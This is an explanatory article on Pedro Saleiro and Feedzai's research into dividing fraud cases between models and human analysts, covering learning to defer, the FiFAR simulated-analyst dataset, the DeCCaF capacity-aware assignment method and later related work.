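# Pedro Saleiro and Feedzai's research on sharing fraud decisions between models and human analysts

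## Why fraud cases are shared between models and analysts, and Saleiro's part in the research

Pedro Saleiro is a machine-learning researcher who co-wrote a series of papers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai on how to divide suspected fraud cases between statistical models and human analysts. Banks and online shops receive far more purchases and account applications than people could review, whereas a model can score all of them. Analysts are slower, but they can learn from a few examples and may know things that aren't in the model's data, so companies use both. The research is about whether the model or an analyst should decide a given case, and if an analyst, which one.

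Saleiro came to this research from work on fairness. After a doctorate at the University of Porto, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Chicago, where he helped build Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for comparing a model's errors across groups of people. He then moved to Feedzai to lead a new group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI, according to his speaker biography for a 2019 PyCon DE tutorial, *Fairness in decision-making with AI*. He had left Feedzai by October 2024 (The Portugal News, 2024). He is now co-founder and Chief AI Officer of Opnova, a startup that automates repetitive IT work, mainly for banks, according to ECO News' *Opnova IA wins Black Hat global startup contest* (2026).

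The series consists of four papers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes what kept existing methods from practical use; Saleiro is second of its four authors. *FiFAR* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset containing the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. The computer-science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Pedro Saleiro*, lists him fifth of seven authors. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeCCaF, a method for assigning cases to analysts with limited time; Saleiro is sixth of eight authors. In 2025, after he had left Feedzai, Alves and colleagues published an expanded account of the dataset in the journal *Scientific Data*, with Saleiro as a co-author. Feedzai has continued the research without him, and he is not a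 co-author of the follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026).

He is a co-author of all four but first author of none, so they are only limited evidence of his own views. There is little other evidence of what he thinks about assigning cases. The 2019 tutorial comes close. In it, Saleiro told his audience that in fraud prevention the analyst often makes the final decision, that this decision is very hard to make, and that a person's power to override a model is itself a source of bias. In Jornal de Negócios' *"Há uma tentativa de escusar de responsabilidades" as empresas de IA* (2026), he argued that accidents with AI will happen and that there is always human responsibility for them, but he was criticizing the large AI companies.

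### How a fraud team reviews cases

Ordinarily, a first model, called the alert model, scores every application by how likely it is to be fraudulent. Applications with low scores are accepted. The small share that score above a threshold become alerts, and each alert goes to a randomly chosen analyst on duty, who accepts or declines the application.

Choosing a threshold means choosing between two kinds of error. In fraud review, a false positive is a legitimate application that the system or the analyst wrongly declines, and a false negative is a fraudulent one that gets through. Saleiro's tutorial has a made-up example in which a model scores 20 cases, six of them truly positive. If the system acts on the four highest scores, it is right about all four but misses two positives. If it acts on the ten highest of the same scores, it catches all six positives but also wrongly acts on four of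 the 14 negatives.

The two errors rarely cost the same. A false positive turns away an honest customer, and the company loses that customer's business. A false negative lets the fraudster in, and the loss can be many times larger. The later papers express this as a cost ratio, λ, the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. At λ = 0.1, turning away ten honest customers costs as much as accepting one fraud. When a listener raised the conflict between the two errors in 2019, Saleiro answered that someone whose valid payment fails cares about false positives, while someone whose card is stolen cares about false negatives. He wanted the bank to choose the balance between them and data scientists to show what each option would do.

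### Two rules for choosing what to refer

The simplest way to decide which cases a person should see is to use the model's own confidence. A system might accept every application with a fraud score below 0.2, decline every one above 0.8 and send those in between to an analyst. This is rejection learning, which goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. In its usual form the system pays a fixed fee for each case it refers, and training looks for the rule that minimises

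Σᵢ [ (1 − sᵢ) · ℓ(Yᵢ, Mᵢ) + sᵢ · γ ]

For each case i, sᵢ is 1 if the system refers the case to an analyst and 0 if the model decides it. Yᵢ is the correct answer, Mᵢ is the model's prediction, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and γ is the fee for a referral. The formula has no term for the analyst who reviews the referred cases.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, which the Feedzai papers cite in its 2018 version, put that person in. They called the result learning to defer. With Hᵢ for the human's prediction, the loss of the whole system becomes

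Σᵢ [ (1 − sᵢ) · ℓ(Yᵢ, Mᵢ) + sᵢ · ℓ(Yᵢ, Hᵢ) + sᵢ · γ ]

The loss counts the model's error where the model decides, and the human's error plus any fixed fee for the human's time where the human decides. Madras and colleagues proved that the two rules are the same when the human's loss is the same on every case, for instance because the human is never wrong. Rejection learning is therefore a special case, and a reasonable rule for a team whose analysts are equally good at every kind of case.

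Suppose a model and an analyst can each decide two applications. On application A, the model has a 55% chance of being right and the analyst 50%. On application B, the model has an 80% chance and the analyst 95%. A rejection rule that refers every case below 60% model confidence sends A to the analyst and leaves B with the model, for an expected 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 errors. Learning to defer also takes the analyst's accuracy into account, so it leaves A with the model and sends B to the analyst, for an expected 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 errors. Over a hundred such pairs, that is 20 fewer expected mistakes with the same number of referrals.

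Madras and colleagues train two neural networks together to find such a rule. One makes the prediction, and the other gives each case a probability of being passed on. Training reduces the expected loss when cases are passed on with those probabilities. In use, the system passes on every case whose probability exceeds one half.

They also add a penalty for treating groups differently. For two groups, 0 and 1, it is

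α · ½ ( |FPR₀ − FPR₁| + |FNR₀ − FNR₁| )

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and α sets how much the gap matters against accuracy. The rates are those of the whole system, human decisions included, so an analyst who is harsh on one group raises the penalty and training shifts that group's cases towards the model. In his tutorial Saleiro was rather impatient with this style of remedy in general. Researchers, he said, turn fairness into an optimisation problem and add a regularisation term, while real organisations have fixed budgets and often cannot change their thresholds or their capacity.

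Madras and colleagues tested the idea on simulated humans: one highly accurate, one strongly biased and one inconsistent. They said they used simulations because real decision-making data is hard to obtain and evaluate, a problem the Feedzai researchers would also face.

### Seven difficulties in a working fraud team

In a paper presented at a workshop of ICML 2022, a machine-learning conference, Leitão and colleagues accepted that learning to defer was the best framework available and examined what would stop a company from using it. The paper contains no experiment, so its conclusions depend on its reasoning, most of which uses one example: an online merchant-fraud operation with thousands of purchases a day, where a model handles the majority and analysts see only the hardest few, say 5%.

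1. Most cases have no human prediction. Training needs the human's error on every past case, and so an analyst's verdict on every past case. Out of 10,000 purchases, a team that reviews 5% has verdicts on 500, and making analysts go through the other 9,500 would defeat the purpose of having a model. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag had proposed in 2020 to learn the analysts' behaviour from the reviewed cases and fill in the rest. Leitão and colleagues object that the 500 are no random sample, since analysts received them because the model was unsure. This may be slightly too strong. If the selection depends only on data the model also sees, verdicts on hard cases are still decent evidence about other hard cases. They are poor evidence about cases where the model is confident, and application B above, the one worth referring, was of that sort.

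2. The classifier specialises away from the cases it defers. Joint training leaves it free to neglect whatever will go to a person. But fraud analysts usually see the model's score and weigh it with their own reading of the case, and on deferred cases that score would now be worthless to them. The system also becomes brittle. If analysts are suddenly unavailable, the model has to decide precisely the cases it never learned. Leitão and colleagues suggest training the classifier first, on everything, and the assignment rule afterwards, which in their view would also remove the need for a human verdict on each case. Madras and colleagues had already mentioned blocking the deferral network's training signal from reaching the classifier, so of the seven this one looks the easiest to repair.

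3. A team has several decision-makers. Analysts differ in their biases, and some specialise in particular fraud patterns, so "the human" in the formula has to become a set of people. Vijay Keswani and colleagues extended learning to defer in this direction in 2021, at the price of a prediction from every analyst on every training case. Fraud teams do not work like that. If all ten members of a team that clears 500 alerts a day had to review each alert, the team would clear 50.

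4. Analysts have limited capacity. Learning to defer looks at one case at a time and picks the best decision-maker for it, so an analyst who is better than her colleagues at everything gets every case. Say she is right on 95% of routine alerts and 90% of hard ones, and a colleague is right on 94% and 60%. With time for one alert each, she should take the hard one, even though she is also the better judge of the routine one. Choosing the more accurate analyst for each alert would give her both, and she has time for only one. Leitão and colleagues grant that it matters less where an employer can hire freely by the task, as on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. A bank's fraud team has a fixed roster.

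5. Labels are selective. A company finds out whether a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase go through. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017; in criminal justice, likewise, a defendant can be rearrested only after a judge grants bail. For a fraud team it means that an analyst's wrong refusals leave no trace, and the human error term in the loss has no truth to compare with. Saleiro had made the same point about automatic declines in 2019. He had also warned that the label itself is often the analyst's call, which would be worse here, because a method that scores analysts against their own verdicts will find them infallible. Leitão and colleagues discuss three ways round. Ruijiang Gao and colleagues replace labels with rewards: zero for a declined purchase, a gain or a loss for an accepted one. That method still requires a human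 prediction for every training case. Another is to fill in missing labels from the consensus of experts, where there is one. The last is to compare decision-makers by how much they decline and how much fraud they nonetheless let through. Of two analysts who each decline a tenth of their cases, the one who lets less fraud pass is doing better, provided their caseloads were alike.

6. Deferral can make unfairness worse. Models and people can both be biased against a protected group, and a system that knows the biases of each can route cases around them. One that ignores them may do harm: Erik Jones and colleagues showed in 2020 that rejection learning can widen existing gaps between groups. A fraud team that adopted a deferral rule for its accuracy alone could end up declining more honest customers from one group than before, with nobody having decided to. Leitão and colleagues call fairness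 "both an opportunity and a threat" on the poster for the paper. It is a different sort of difficulty from the others, since Madras and colleagues had built a remedy into the method from the start; the complaint is that several later methods dropped it.

7. The environment changes. New trends alter the data, a process known as concept drift, and fraudsters change tactics in answer to the detection system itself. Analysts change too, as they gain experience or react to a new way of receiving cases. A fraud system therefore needs regular retraining. But once learning to defer is running, it produces exactly the patchy record described under the first difficulty, with human verdicts on the deferred cases and none on the rest. A company willing to pay analysts to label a full training set could launch the system once. It would have to pay again for every update.

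The list does not include unequal error costs. Leitão and colleagues define the loss for a human decision as zero if it is right and one if it is wrong, whether the mistake was turning away a customer or letting in a fraud. Two years later, Alves and colleagues put the neglect of such costs first among the obstacles to practical use, ahead of missing human predictions and limited working time.

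## How the FiFAR dataset simulates fraud analysts and their workloads

A rule that can send any case to any analyst is hard to test on ordinary records, because the tester needs to know what each analyst would have decided on each case. The records also need to show who made each decision and include enough decisions per person to reveal that person's strengths. For *FiFAR*, the Feedzai researchers looked for public datasets that met these conditions and found only two, neither about fraud. One contains 4,374 chest X-rays with readings from 22 experts. The other contains 1,471 tweets that 170 crowd workers marked for hate speech or offensive language. Each worker marked about 87 tweets, so someone with a 10% error rate would make only about nine mistakes.

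They therefore simulated the analysts. Madras and colleagues had done this by training a second model to stand in for the person, but that model learns from much the same data as the first, so the two may agree more often than a model and a person would. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag had used a simpler simulation for image recognition, in which a person always recognises some of ten kinds of object and guesses at the rest. An assignment rule then only has to learn which kinds the person recognises. In FiFAR, an analyst's chance of a mistake depends on many details of the application.

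### The applications

The applications come from the Bank Account Fraud dataset, which Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, including Saleiro, built from a large consumer bank's records and described in *Turning the Tables* (2022). People apply for accounts at this bank online. A fraudster impersonates someone or invents a person, runs up the new account's line of credit and disappears, and the bank bears the loss.

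To protect the applicants, the researchers added random noise to the real records and replaced exact ages and incomes with bands. They then trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial records and the other is trained to distinguish them from the training data. The resulting dataset has one million artificial applications spread over eight months, each with 30 features, such as the applicant's employment status and whether the phone number is valid. About 1.1% of the applications are fraudulent. The monthly share of fraud in the bank's records ranged from 0.85% to 1.5%, and the artificial data roughly follow that pattern.

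The artificial data lost some of the signal in the original data. At a false positive rate of 5%, a model trained and tested on the original data caught 75.4% of frauds, while one trained and tested on the artificial data caught about 55%. A model in FiFAR is therefore weaker than one at the bank would be, which may leave analysts more room to improve on its decisions.

The artificial data are also biased against older applicants. Among the most accurate models that Jesus and colleagues trained, legitimate applicants over 50 were more than three times as likely as younger ones to be flagged as fraudulent. These models scored around 0.3 on predictive equality, the lower of the two groups' false positive rates divided by the higher, where 1 means equal rates. Fraud is about twice as common in the older group, possibly because banks give older customers larger credit lines and fraudsters prefer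 to impersonate them.

FiFAR leaves out one difficulty of real fraud work, selective labels, which arises because banks usually don't learn whether the applications they declined were fraudulent. The bank had screened out few applicants before opening accounts, and the researchers kept only applications whose outcome it later learned. The dataset therefore records whether each application was fraudulent, including those that a simulated analyst declines.

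### How a simulated analyst makes mistakes

To produce a decision, the simulation starts from the correct answer and swaps it for the wrong one with a certain probability. That probability has one formula for legitimate applications and another for fraudulent ones:

P(declines | legitimate) = σ(β₀ − α · s)

P(accepts | fraudulent) = σ(β₁ + α · s)

where s = (w · x + w_M · M) / √(w · w + w_M²)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The list x holds the application's features as numbers, and w holds the weight this analyst gives each one. M is a rescaled version of the alert model's score, and w_M is the analyst's weight for it. These combine into s, which is in effect how legitimate the application looks to this analyst. When s is high, the analyst is less likely to reject an honest applicant and more likely to approve a fraudster.

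The base terms β₀ and β₁ set how often the analyst makes each kind of error when s is zero. Having two terms allows one analyst to be strict and another lenient. The strength α controls how much the chance of error varies between applications. The formula divides by the overall size of the weights, so they determine only how much each detail counts relative to the others.

Suppose an analyst with a base term β₀ of −1 and a strength of 4 reviews three legitimate applications with s equal to −0.25, 0 and 0.25. The chances of wrongly declining them are σ(0) = 50%, σ(−1) = 27% and σ(−2) = 12%. If β₁ is also −1, the chances of wrongly accepting fraudulent applications with the same s values are 12%, 27% and 50%. With a strength of zero, the analyst would err 27% of the time on every application. With a strength of 40, the analyst would almost always decline the first legitimate application and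 almost never the third. For the smaller teams in the DeCCaF experiments, Alves and colleagues drew strengths close to 4 to get a wide range of error probabilities.

The model's score enters the formula as M, which is zero at the alert threshold, −½ for a score of 0 and ½ for a score of 1. An analyst with a negative w_M is more suspicious of applications with high scores. Similarly, a negative weight on age makes an analyst more likely to reject honest older applicants. Decisions are also partly random, so an analyst can decide two identical applications differently. The researchers wanted this inconsistency because studies have found it in trained professionals such as judges and software estimators.

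The 50 analysts belong to four groups. Standard analysts use the model's score and an average of twelve features, and are on average as unfair to older applicants as the model is. Unfair analysts are more likely to decline honest older applicants. Model-agreeing analysts rely heavily on the score, and sparse analysts use fewer features. Some of the 50 perform worse than the model, as the researchers expected of some people in a real team. The groups have similar overall error rates, so a method has to learn which analysts err on which applications instead of relying on each group's average accuracy.

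### Workloads and test scenarios

FiFAR divides the applications into batches, each standing for a period such as a working day, and limits how many cases each analyst can take per batch. A monthly limit alone wouldn't be realistic, because an analyst who can review 400 cases a month can't review all 400 on the last day. The limits form a capacity matrix, with a row for each batch and a column for each analyst. A row that begins 20, 20, 0 means the first two analysts can each take 20 cases in that batch and the third is away.

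Five settings determine the batches and the matrix:

| Setting | What it controls | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Applications per batch | 250 or 5,000 |
| Deferral rate | Largest share of a batch that analysts can review | 20% or 50% |
| Absence rate | Share of analysts away in each batch | None or 50% |
| Spread of capacity | Whether analysts have equal limits | Equal, or varying with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean |
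| Pool | Which analysts can be on the team | All four groups, or one group alone |

With batches of 5,000 cases, a deferral rate of 20% and nobody absent, the team can review 1,000 cases per batch, or 20 per analyst. If capacities vary, most analysts get between 16 and 24. The researchers tested the mixed pool under all 16 combinations of the other settings, and each single group under only the four combinations with no absences and equal capacities. Repeating these 32 combinations with different random draws of batches, absences and capacities gave 300 test scenarios.

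The split by month imitates the order in which a company would collect its data. The researchers trained the alert model on the first three months and used the fourth to set its threshold at 0.051, where it wrongly flags 5% of legitimate applications and catches 57.9% of frauds. The analysts also begin work in the fourth month. The researchers trained the assignment methods on months four to six, tuned them on month seven, and tested them on month eight.

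In one version of the training months, each case has only one analyst's verdict, as in a real fraud team. The test month has all 50 verdicts for each case, so a researcher can score any assignment. The data also change over time. Alves and colleagues reported that the share of frauds caught by an alert model with an unchanged threshold fell to 52.1% over months four to eight.

### How far the simulated analysts resemble real ones

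In May 2025 Feedzai released OpenL2D, the program that generates the simulated analysts, together with FiFAR and the journal article in *Scientific Data*. Other researchers can use it to change the analysts' properties and build similar datasets for other fields. Feedzai's press release (2025) describes the applications in FiFAR as "30,000 real-world financial cases", which is misleading because the applications are artificial too. They statistically resemble a real bank's applications, but no real person submitted them. The 30,000 are probably the alerts, since five of the eight months contain roughly 600,000 applications and the alert model flags about 5% of them.

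In 2023, the researchers wrote in *FiFAR* that simulated analysts cannot replace people, and that a company would need real analysts' decisions to train a system for actual use. They also warned that the simulation may amplify bias, because each feature pushes an analyst's errors in only one direction. For example, if older applicants have usually lived longer at their address and a simulated analyst distrusts long stays, the formula produces more wrongful declines of older people, even if the analyst gives age itself no weight. The formula also cannot represent an analyst who distrusts both very short and very long stays, or one who worries about a long stay only when the phone number is also new.

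Another limitation is that every simulated decision starts from the correct answer. Real analysts do better than a model when they notice information the model lacks, and nobody knows beforehand how often that will happen. In FiFAR, the researchers set how often it happens when they choose the base terms and weights. The dataset is therefore good for testing whether a method can find and use differences between analysts, but a bank can't use it to measure how large those differences are among its own staff.

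Some evidence about real analysts comes from *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, including Saleiro. The study tested whether explanations of a model's score help people who review fraud. Three professional analysts, all the staff available, reviewed past purchases from a large online merchant under seven conditions, with 500 purchases in each. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts could approve, decline or escalate each purchase to a senior colleague.

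With only the purchase data, the analysts took 79.2 seconds per case on average and were right 76.6% of the time. When they also saw the model's score, the time fell to 51.3 seconds and accuracy rose to 82.2%. They wrongly declined 12% of legitimate purchases instead of 18.7%, and caught about the same share of fraud, 49.3% compared with 48.6%. Adding explanations made them slower and no more accurate. The conditions ran in a fixed order, with the score second, so practice may account for some of the gain. Even so, the results support FiFAR's assumption that a visible score affects what analysts decide.

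Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the three analysts differed in speed, but not significantly in how much money their mistakes cost. This gives less support to the assumption that analysts differ greatly in skill, although a sample of three is weak evidence either way. The assumption matters because choosing between analysts helps only if they are good at different things.

The merchant's analysts were also far more lenient than the simulated ones. In the DeCCaF experiments, which use the same formula, the simulated teams caught about 83% of the frauds among their alerts and wrongly declined about 28% of the legitimate applications, in the scenario with the standard alert rate and cost ratio. Neither set of figures is wrong, since the merchant's analysts reviewed purchases and the simulated teams reviewed bank account applications, but a method tuned to one team could do badly with the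 other.

FiFAR's workloads are also heavy. The merchant's model automatically approved 82.1% of purchases and declined 3.2%, leaving about 15% for review. A deferral rate of 20% is not far from that, but a rate of 50% would have people reviewing half of all applications. FiFAR's analysts also cannot escalate cases, whereas the merchant's analysts escalated 5.9% of purchases without the score and 2.2% with it.

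Details like these can change a result even when the analysts are real. In an earlier experiment, published in 2021, Sérgio Jesus, Catarina Belém and colleagues, again including Saleiro, tested the same three analysts on a set of purchases, half of which were fraudulent. Seeing the model's score made the analysts faster but much less accurate. In the later experiment, which used the true fraud rate and changed some other parts of the design, the score made them more accurate.

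In interviews after the experiment, the analysts described a job that keeps changing. Managers tell them what to aim for, and the pace expected around Black Friday differs from the rest of the year. Some analysts specialise in expensive purchases or in a particular region. They also learn from regular feedback, which includes cases they got wrong. FiFAR's simulated analysts, however, keep the same weights and base terms from the fourth month to the eighth.

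## How the DeCCaF method assigns cases under error costs and workload limits

FiFAR's analysts make mistakes on different kinds of applications, so a team can lower its losses by choosing who gets which case. DeCCaF, the "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework" that Alves and colleagues published in July 2024, makes this choice for a batch of alerts at once. It has three parts: a classifier that estimates how likely an alert is to be fraud, a model that predicts how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly, and a solver that uses these estimates to divide the batch.

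### Predicting who will be right

The classifier is separate from the alert model and scores only the alerts. Alves and colleagues built it with LightGBM, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Trees that ask at most two questions in a row worked best. Training minimises the logistic loss

−(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ · log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · log(1 − pᵢ) ]

where N is the number of past alerts, yᵢ is 1 if alert i was fraudulent and 0 if it was legitimate, and pᵢ is the classifier's estimate that it was fraudulent. This loss punishes confident mistakes heavily. An estimate of 0.5 for a real fraud adds 0.7 to the sum, and an estimate of 0.01 adds 4.6. With enough data, the estimates approach the true frequencies, so that about 30% of the alerts with an estimate of 0.30 turn out to be fraudulent.

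DeCCaF then treats the classifier as one more decision-maker. The classifier's chance of being right is p if it declines an alert and 1 − p if it accepts. It is trained on all the alerts, including those later assigned to people, as the 2022 paper suggested.

The human expertise model takes an application and an analyst's identity, and estimates the chance that this analyst will be right. A row of its training data might record that analyst 3 reviewed a certain application and got it wrong. The loss has the same form as before:

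−(1/N) Σᵢ [ rᵢ · log P(xᵢ, jᵢ) + (1 − rᵢ) · log(1 − P(xᵢ, jᵢ)) ]

Here xᵢ is the application, jᵢ is the analyst who reviewed it, rᵢ is 1 if that analyst was right and 0 otherwise, and P is the model's estimate. xᵢ can include the alert model's score, since analysts see it too.

DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision per past case for training, because the loss has no term for what the other analysts would have decided. To predict how analyst 5 would do on a new application, the system takes the application and the analyst's number, 5, as inputs. The estimate is based on analyst 5's record with similar applications and on colleagues' records.

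DeCCaF differs from a method that Rajeev Verma and colleagues proposed in 2023, a baseline in the experiments, mainly because it shares information across the team. Verma's method has a separate model for each analyst. It originally assumed a verdict from every analyst on every training case, but Alves and colleagues point out that each model can learn from its own analyst's cases alone. This leaves each model with little data, since each simulated analyst had only about 2,900 past decisions, about 330 of them on frauds. A joint model can learn from the whole team's decisions and still adjust for the individual analyst.

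The simulated teams suit a joint model rather well because Alves and colleagues drew the analysts' weights so that all nine rely on the alert model's score and are biased against older applicants. Pooling analysts' records might help less in a real team whose members shared fewer habits.

### Assigning a whole batch

If analysts had unlimited time, the system could give each case to whoever was most likely to be right. Alves and colleagues show that, with enough data, their two separately trained models lead to the best possible choice for each case. When time is limited, the choices depend on one another, so the solver has to assign the cases together.

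Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if case i goes to decision-maker j and 0 if it doesn't. Pᵢⱼ is the estimated chance that j will be right about case i, and Hⱼ is the number of cases j can take in this batch. The solver looks for the assignment with the highest value of

Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · Aᵢⱼ

such that Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = 1 for every case and Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ = Hⱼ for every analyst. In words, every case gets exactly one decision-maker, and every analyst gets a full workload. A company that wanted to treat the workload as a maximum could replace the second equals sign with "at most".

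The formula in the paper has "arg min" where it should have "arg max", so taken literally it would give the worst available assignment. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the text describes maximising the probability of correct decisions. Pearson's 2024 master's thesis at Instituto Superior Técnico, which preceded the Feedzai follow-up paper, gives the same sum with "argmax".

Suppose analysts A and B can each take one case, with these chances of being right:

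| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Case 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

A greedy system takes the cases in order and gives each to the best analyst who still has time. Case 1 goes to A, which leaves B for case 2, and the expected number of correct decisions is 0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50. Giving case 1 to B and case 2 to A yields 0.85 + 0.88 = 1.73, because the team loses 0.05 on the first case but gains 0.28 on the second. If case 2 had come first, the greedy system would have found the better assignment, so its results depend partly on the order in which alerts arrive. Alves and colleagues used this greedy rule for the rival method, which can't handle capacity limits by itself. Any advantage of DeCCaF over that method may come from the joint model, the solver or both.

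DeCCaF applies the workload limits only at this last step. If an analyst calls in sick, the company sets that person's capacity to zero for the day and runs the solver again, without retraining. Anqi Mao and colleagues had instead added a fixed penalty for using each expert during training, which makes the system less likely to overuse someone but can't account for changes in a team's schedule.

The drawback is that the solver needs a batch of alerts, so some have to wait while others come in. Smaller batches shorten the wait but give the solver fewer cases to weigh against each other. A wait of a few hours may be acceptable for bank account applications, but it would be harder to justify for a card payment at a shop.

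### How error costs enter the method

The calculations so far treat all mistakes alike. To minimise the bank's losses, DeCCaF counts each missed fraud as 1 and each wrongly declined applicant as λ. It applies these costs in training by giving fraudulent cases a weight of 1 and legitimate cases a weight of λ in the loss functions of both the classifier and the human expertise model. This relies on a result that Bianca Zadrozny and colleagues published in 2003: the rule with the lowest error rate on data weighted by cost also has the lowest expected cost on the original data.

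Take an alert with a 10% chance of being fraud, at λ = 0.057. A classifier without weights would accept it, since it is probably legitimate. With weights, the classifier's output becomes

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.057 × 0.90) = 0.66

and it declines. The expected costs agree with this choice: accepting costs 0.10 on average, and declining costs 0.057 × 0.90 = 0.051. The weighted output is no longer the plain chance of fraud, however. It reaches one half when the real chance is only about 5.4%.

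The dataset doesn't record what each kind of mistake cost the bank, so Alves and colleagues inferred λ from the alert model's threshold. A bank that chooses its threshold t sensibly should be indifferent between accepting and declining an applicant whose fraud probability is exactly t, so (1 − t) · λ = t, or λ = t / (1 − t). They report a λ of 0.057, at which one missed fraud costs as much as about 17.5 wrongly declined applicants. The threshold they print, 0.051, would actually give 0.054, or about 18.6 applicants. The discrepancy is small, and they used 0.057 in the experiments.

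A larger uncertainty is whether the threshold reflects the bank's costs at all. It was set to wrongly flag 5% of legitimate applications. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that a different model would have a different threshold at that target, and so a different λ, even if the bank's losses were the same. They treat 0.057 as the default λ and also test values one-fifth and five times as large. A company adopting the method would need to calculate λ from its own accounts.

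### A missing factor in the solver's sum

The weighting causes a problem when the solver adds up the estimates. The following analysis is original and does not come from the paper.

For a given case, let p be the chance of fraud, a the chance that the analyst declines it if it is fraudulent, and b the chance that the analyst accepts it if it is legitimate. The expected cost of giving the case to this analyst is

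C = p(1 − a) + λ(1 − p)(1 − b)

A human expertise model trained with cost weights estimates a weighted chance of being right:

P = [ p · a + λ(1 − p) · b ] / W, where W = p + λ(1 − p)

W is the expected cost of getting the case wrong. Substituting P into the first formula gives

C = W · (1 − P)

The cheapest assignment is therefore the one with the highest total of W · P, but the printed formula adds up only P. This makes no difference for a single case, because W is the same whoever decides it. Across a batch, however, the solver gives a 0.10 increase in P the same weight on a low-risk case as on a high-risk one, where it may save several times as much money.

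At λ = 0.057, an alert with p = 0.02 has a W of 0.076, and an alert with p = 0.30 has a W of 0.340, about 4.5 times as much. Suppose a strong analyst and a weaker one have time for one alert each, and each analyst is as accurate on fraudulent applications as on legitimate ones. The strong analyst has a 0.90 chance of being right on either alert, while the weaker one has a 0.75 chance on the low-risk alert and a 0.80 chance on the high-risk alert.

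| The strong analyst takes | Sum of P | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The low-risk alert | 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70 | 0.076 × 0.10 + 0.340 × 0.20 = 0.076 |
| The high-risk alert | 0.75 + 0.90 = 1.65 | 0.076 × 0.25 + 0.340 × 0.10 = 0.053 |

The printed formula assigns the low-risk alert to the strong analyst, which costs over 40% more than the opposite assignment. The distortion grows as the difference between the two error costs increases. For the same two alerts, W differs by a factor of 1.7 at λ = 0.285 and by nearly 10 at λ = 0.0114. If both errors cost the same, W is 1 for every case and there is no distortion.

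The repair needs no new training. If q is the weighted classifier's output for a case, then W = λ / (1 − (1 − λ) · q), and the solver can multiply the case's estimates by W. Alves and colleagues measured savings by counting the cost of the resulting decisions, so their measurements don't depend on this argument. If their experiments used the sum as printed, the repair could have increased the savings.

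Alves and colleagues planned to study a related change for payment fraud, where the loss depends on the size of the purchase. The models would predict the cost of a decision directly, and a solver that added up these predicted costs would not need the extra factor.

### What the training data must contain

DeCCaF needs only one analyst's decision per case, but it also needs a label showing whether that decision was right. FiFAR has these labels for every case, but a real bank would have selective labels, because it would not know whether the applications its analysts declined were fraudulent. If the bank assumed that those refusals were correct, the strictest analyst would look like the best, and the solver would send that person the cases where a wrongful refusal was most likely.

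The method also depends on how past cases were assigned to analysts. In the experiments, Alves and colleagues assigned the training alerts at random, so every analyst had a record with every common kind of alert. Real teams may not assign cases at random. If a manager had been giving the hardest cases to the best analyst for reasons that the data don't record, the model would underestimate that analyst's skill because it couldn't fully account for the difficulty of the cases.

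Using DeCCaF would end the random assignment of cases. An analyst who is good with suspicious phone numbers would get many such cases and few others, leaving little data on the rest of that person's work for the next round of training. Alves and colleagues also worry that a highly skilled analyst might receive the hardest cases, make more mistakes as a result, and do worse in a performance review than a colleague with easy ones.

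They propose to keep assigning some cases at random from time to time. These cases would allow a fair comparison between analysts and provide new training data as people's habits change. Random assignment would also make some decisions worse, since a randomly chosen analyst is often not the best one for the case. The paper doesn't test how many random cases a team would need.

Two more recent papers address the same weakness by learning while the system runs. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that DeCCaF depends on estimates of expert error made from past data before assignment begins. The paper's own system works with limited review capacity and updates its deferral rule using feedback after each human review. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns what each decision-maker is good at while respecting each one's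 capacity limit. Those limits apply over the long run, whereas a fraud analyst's limit applies every day.

### Later methods for missing verdicts, workload and changing data

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) handle missing verdicts and workload differently from DeCCaF. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, they treat the verdicts that experts never gave as unknown quantities to estimate. Training repeatedly uses the current models to infer probable values for those verdicts and who should decide each case, then refits the models to the completed data. Between these two steps, it adjusts the assignment probabilities so that each expert's average share of the work stays within chosen bounds, such as 10% to 15%.

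Nguyen and colleagues were concerned about overwork in radiology. They cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a case on a day when he read 162, against an average of 50. They also found that penalties are an unreliable way to control workload. In one test they wanted the model to handle 20% of images alone, but it handled none with a small penalty and all of them with a large one.

Their method matched or surpassed earlier ones on image datasets, including medical images with verdicts from real experts, after they removed some of the verdicts at random. It can also assign each case as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. But the workload bounds are part of training and hold on average, so the method is less suited than DeCCaF to a team whose roster changes daily.

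Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, limit the total amount of human work. They set a target for coverage (the share of cases the model decides alone) and add a training penalty that grows while coverage stays below the target. Their system can also combine the model's prediction with one chosen expert's, which gives it 2M + 1 options for a team of M experts. On six image datasets, three with real human verdicts, it was generally more accurate than the competing methods at every level of coverage.

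Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't limit how many cases each expert receives. They tested it on a set of pathology images where one of three pathologists was right 99% of the time, and they report as a strength that the system learned to pick that pathologist. In a fraud team, the same behaviour would send one analyst more cases than anyone could review, which DeCCaF's capacity limits are meant to prevent.

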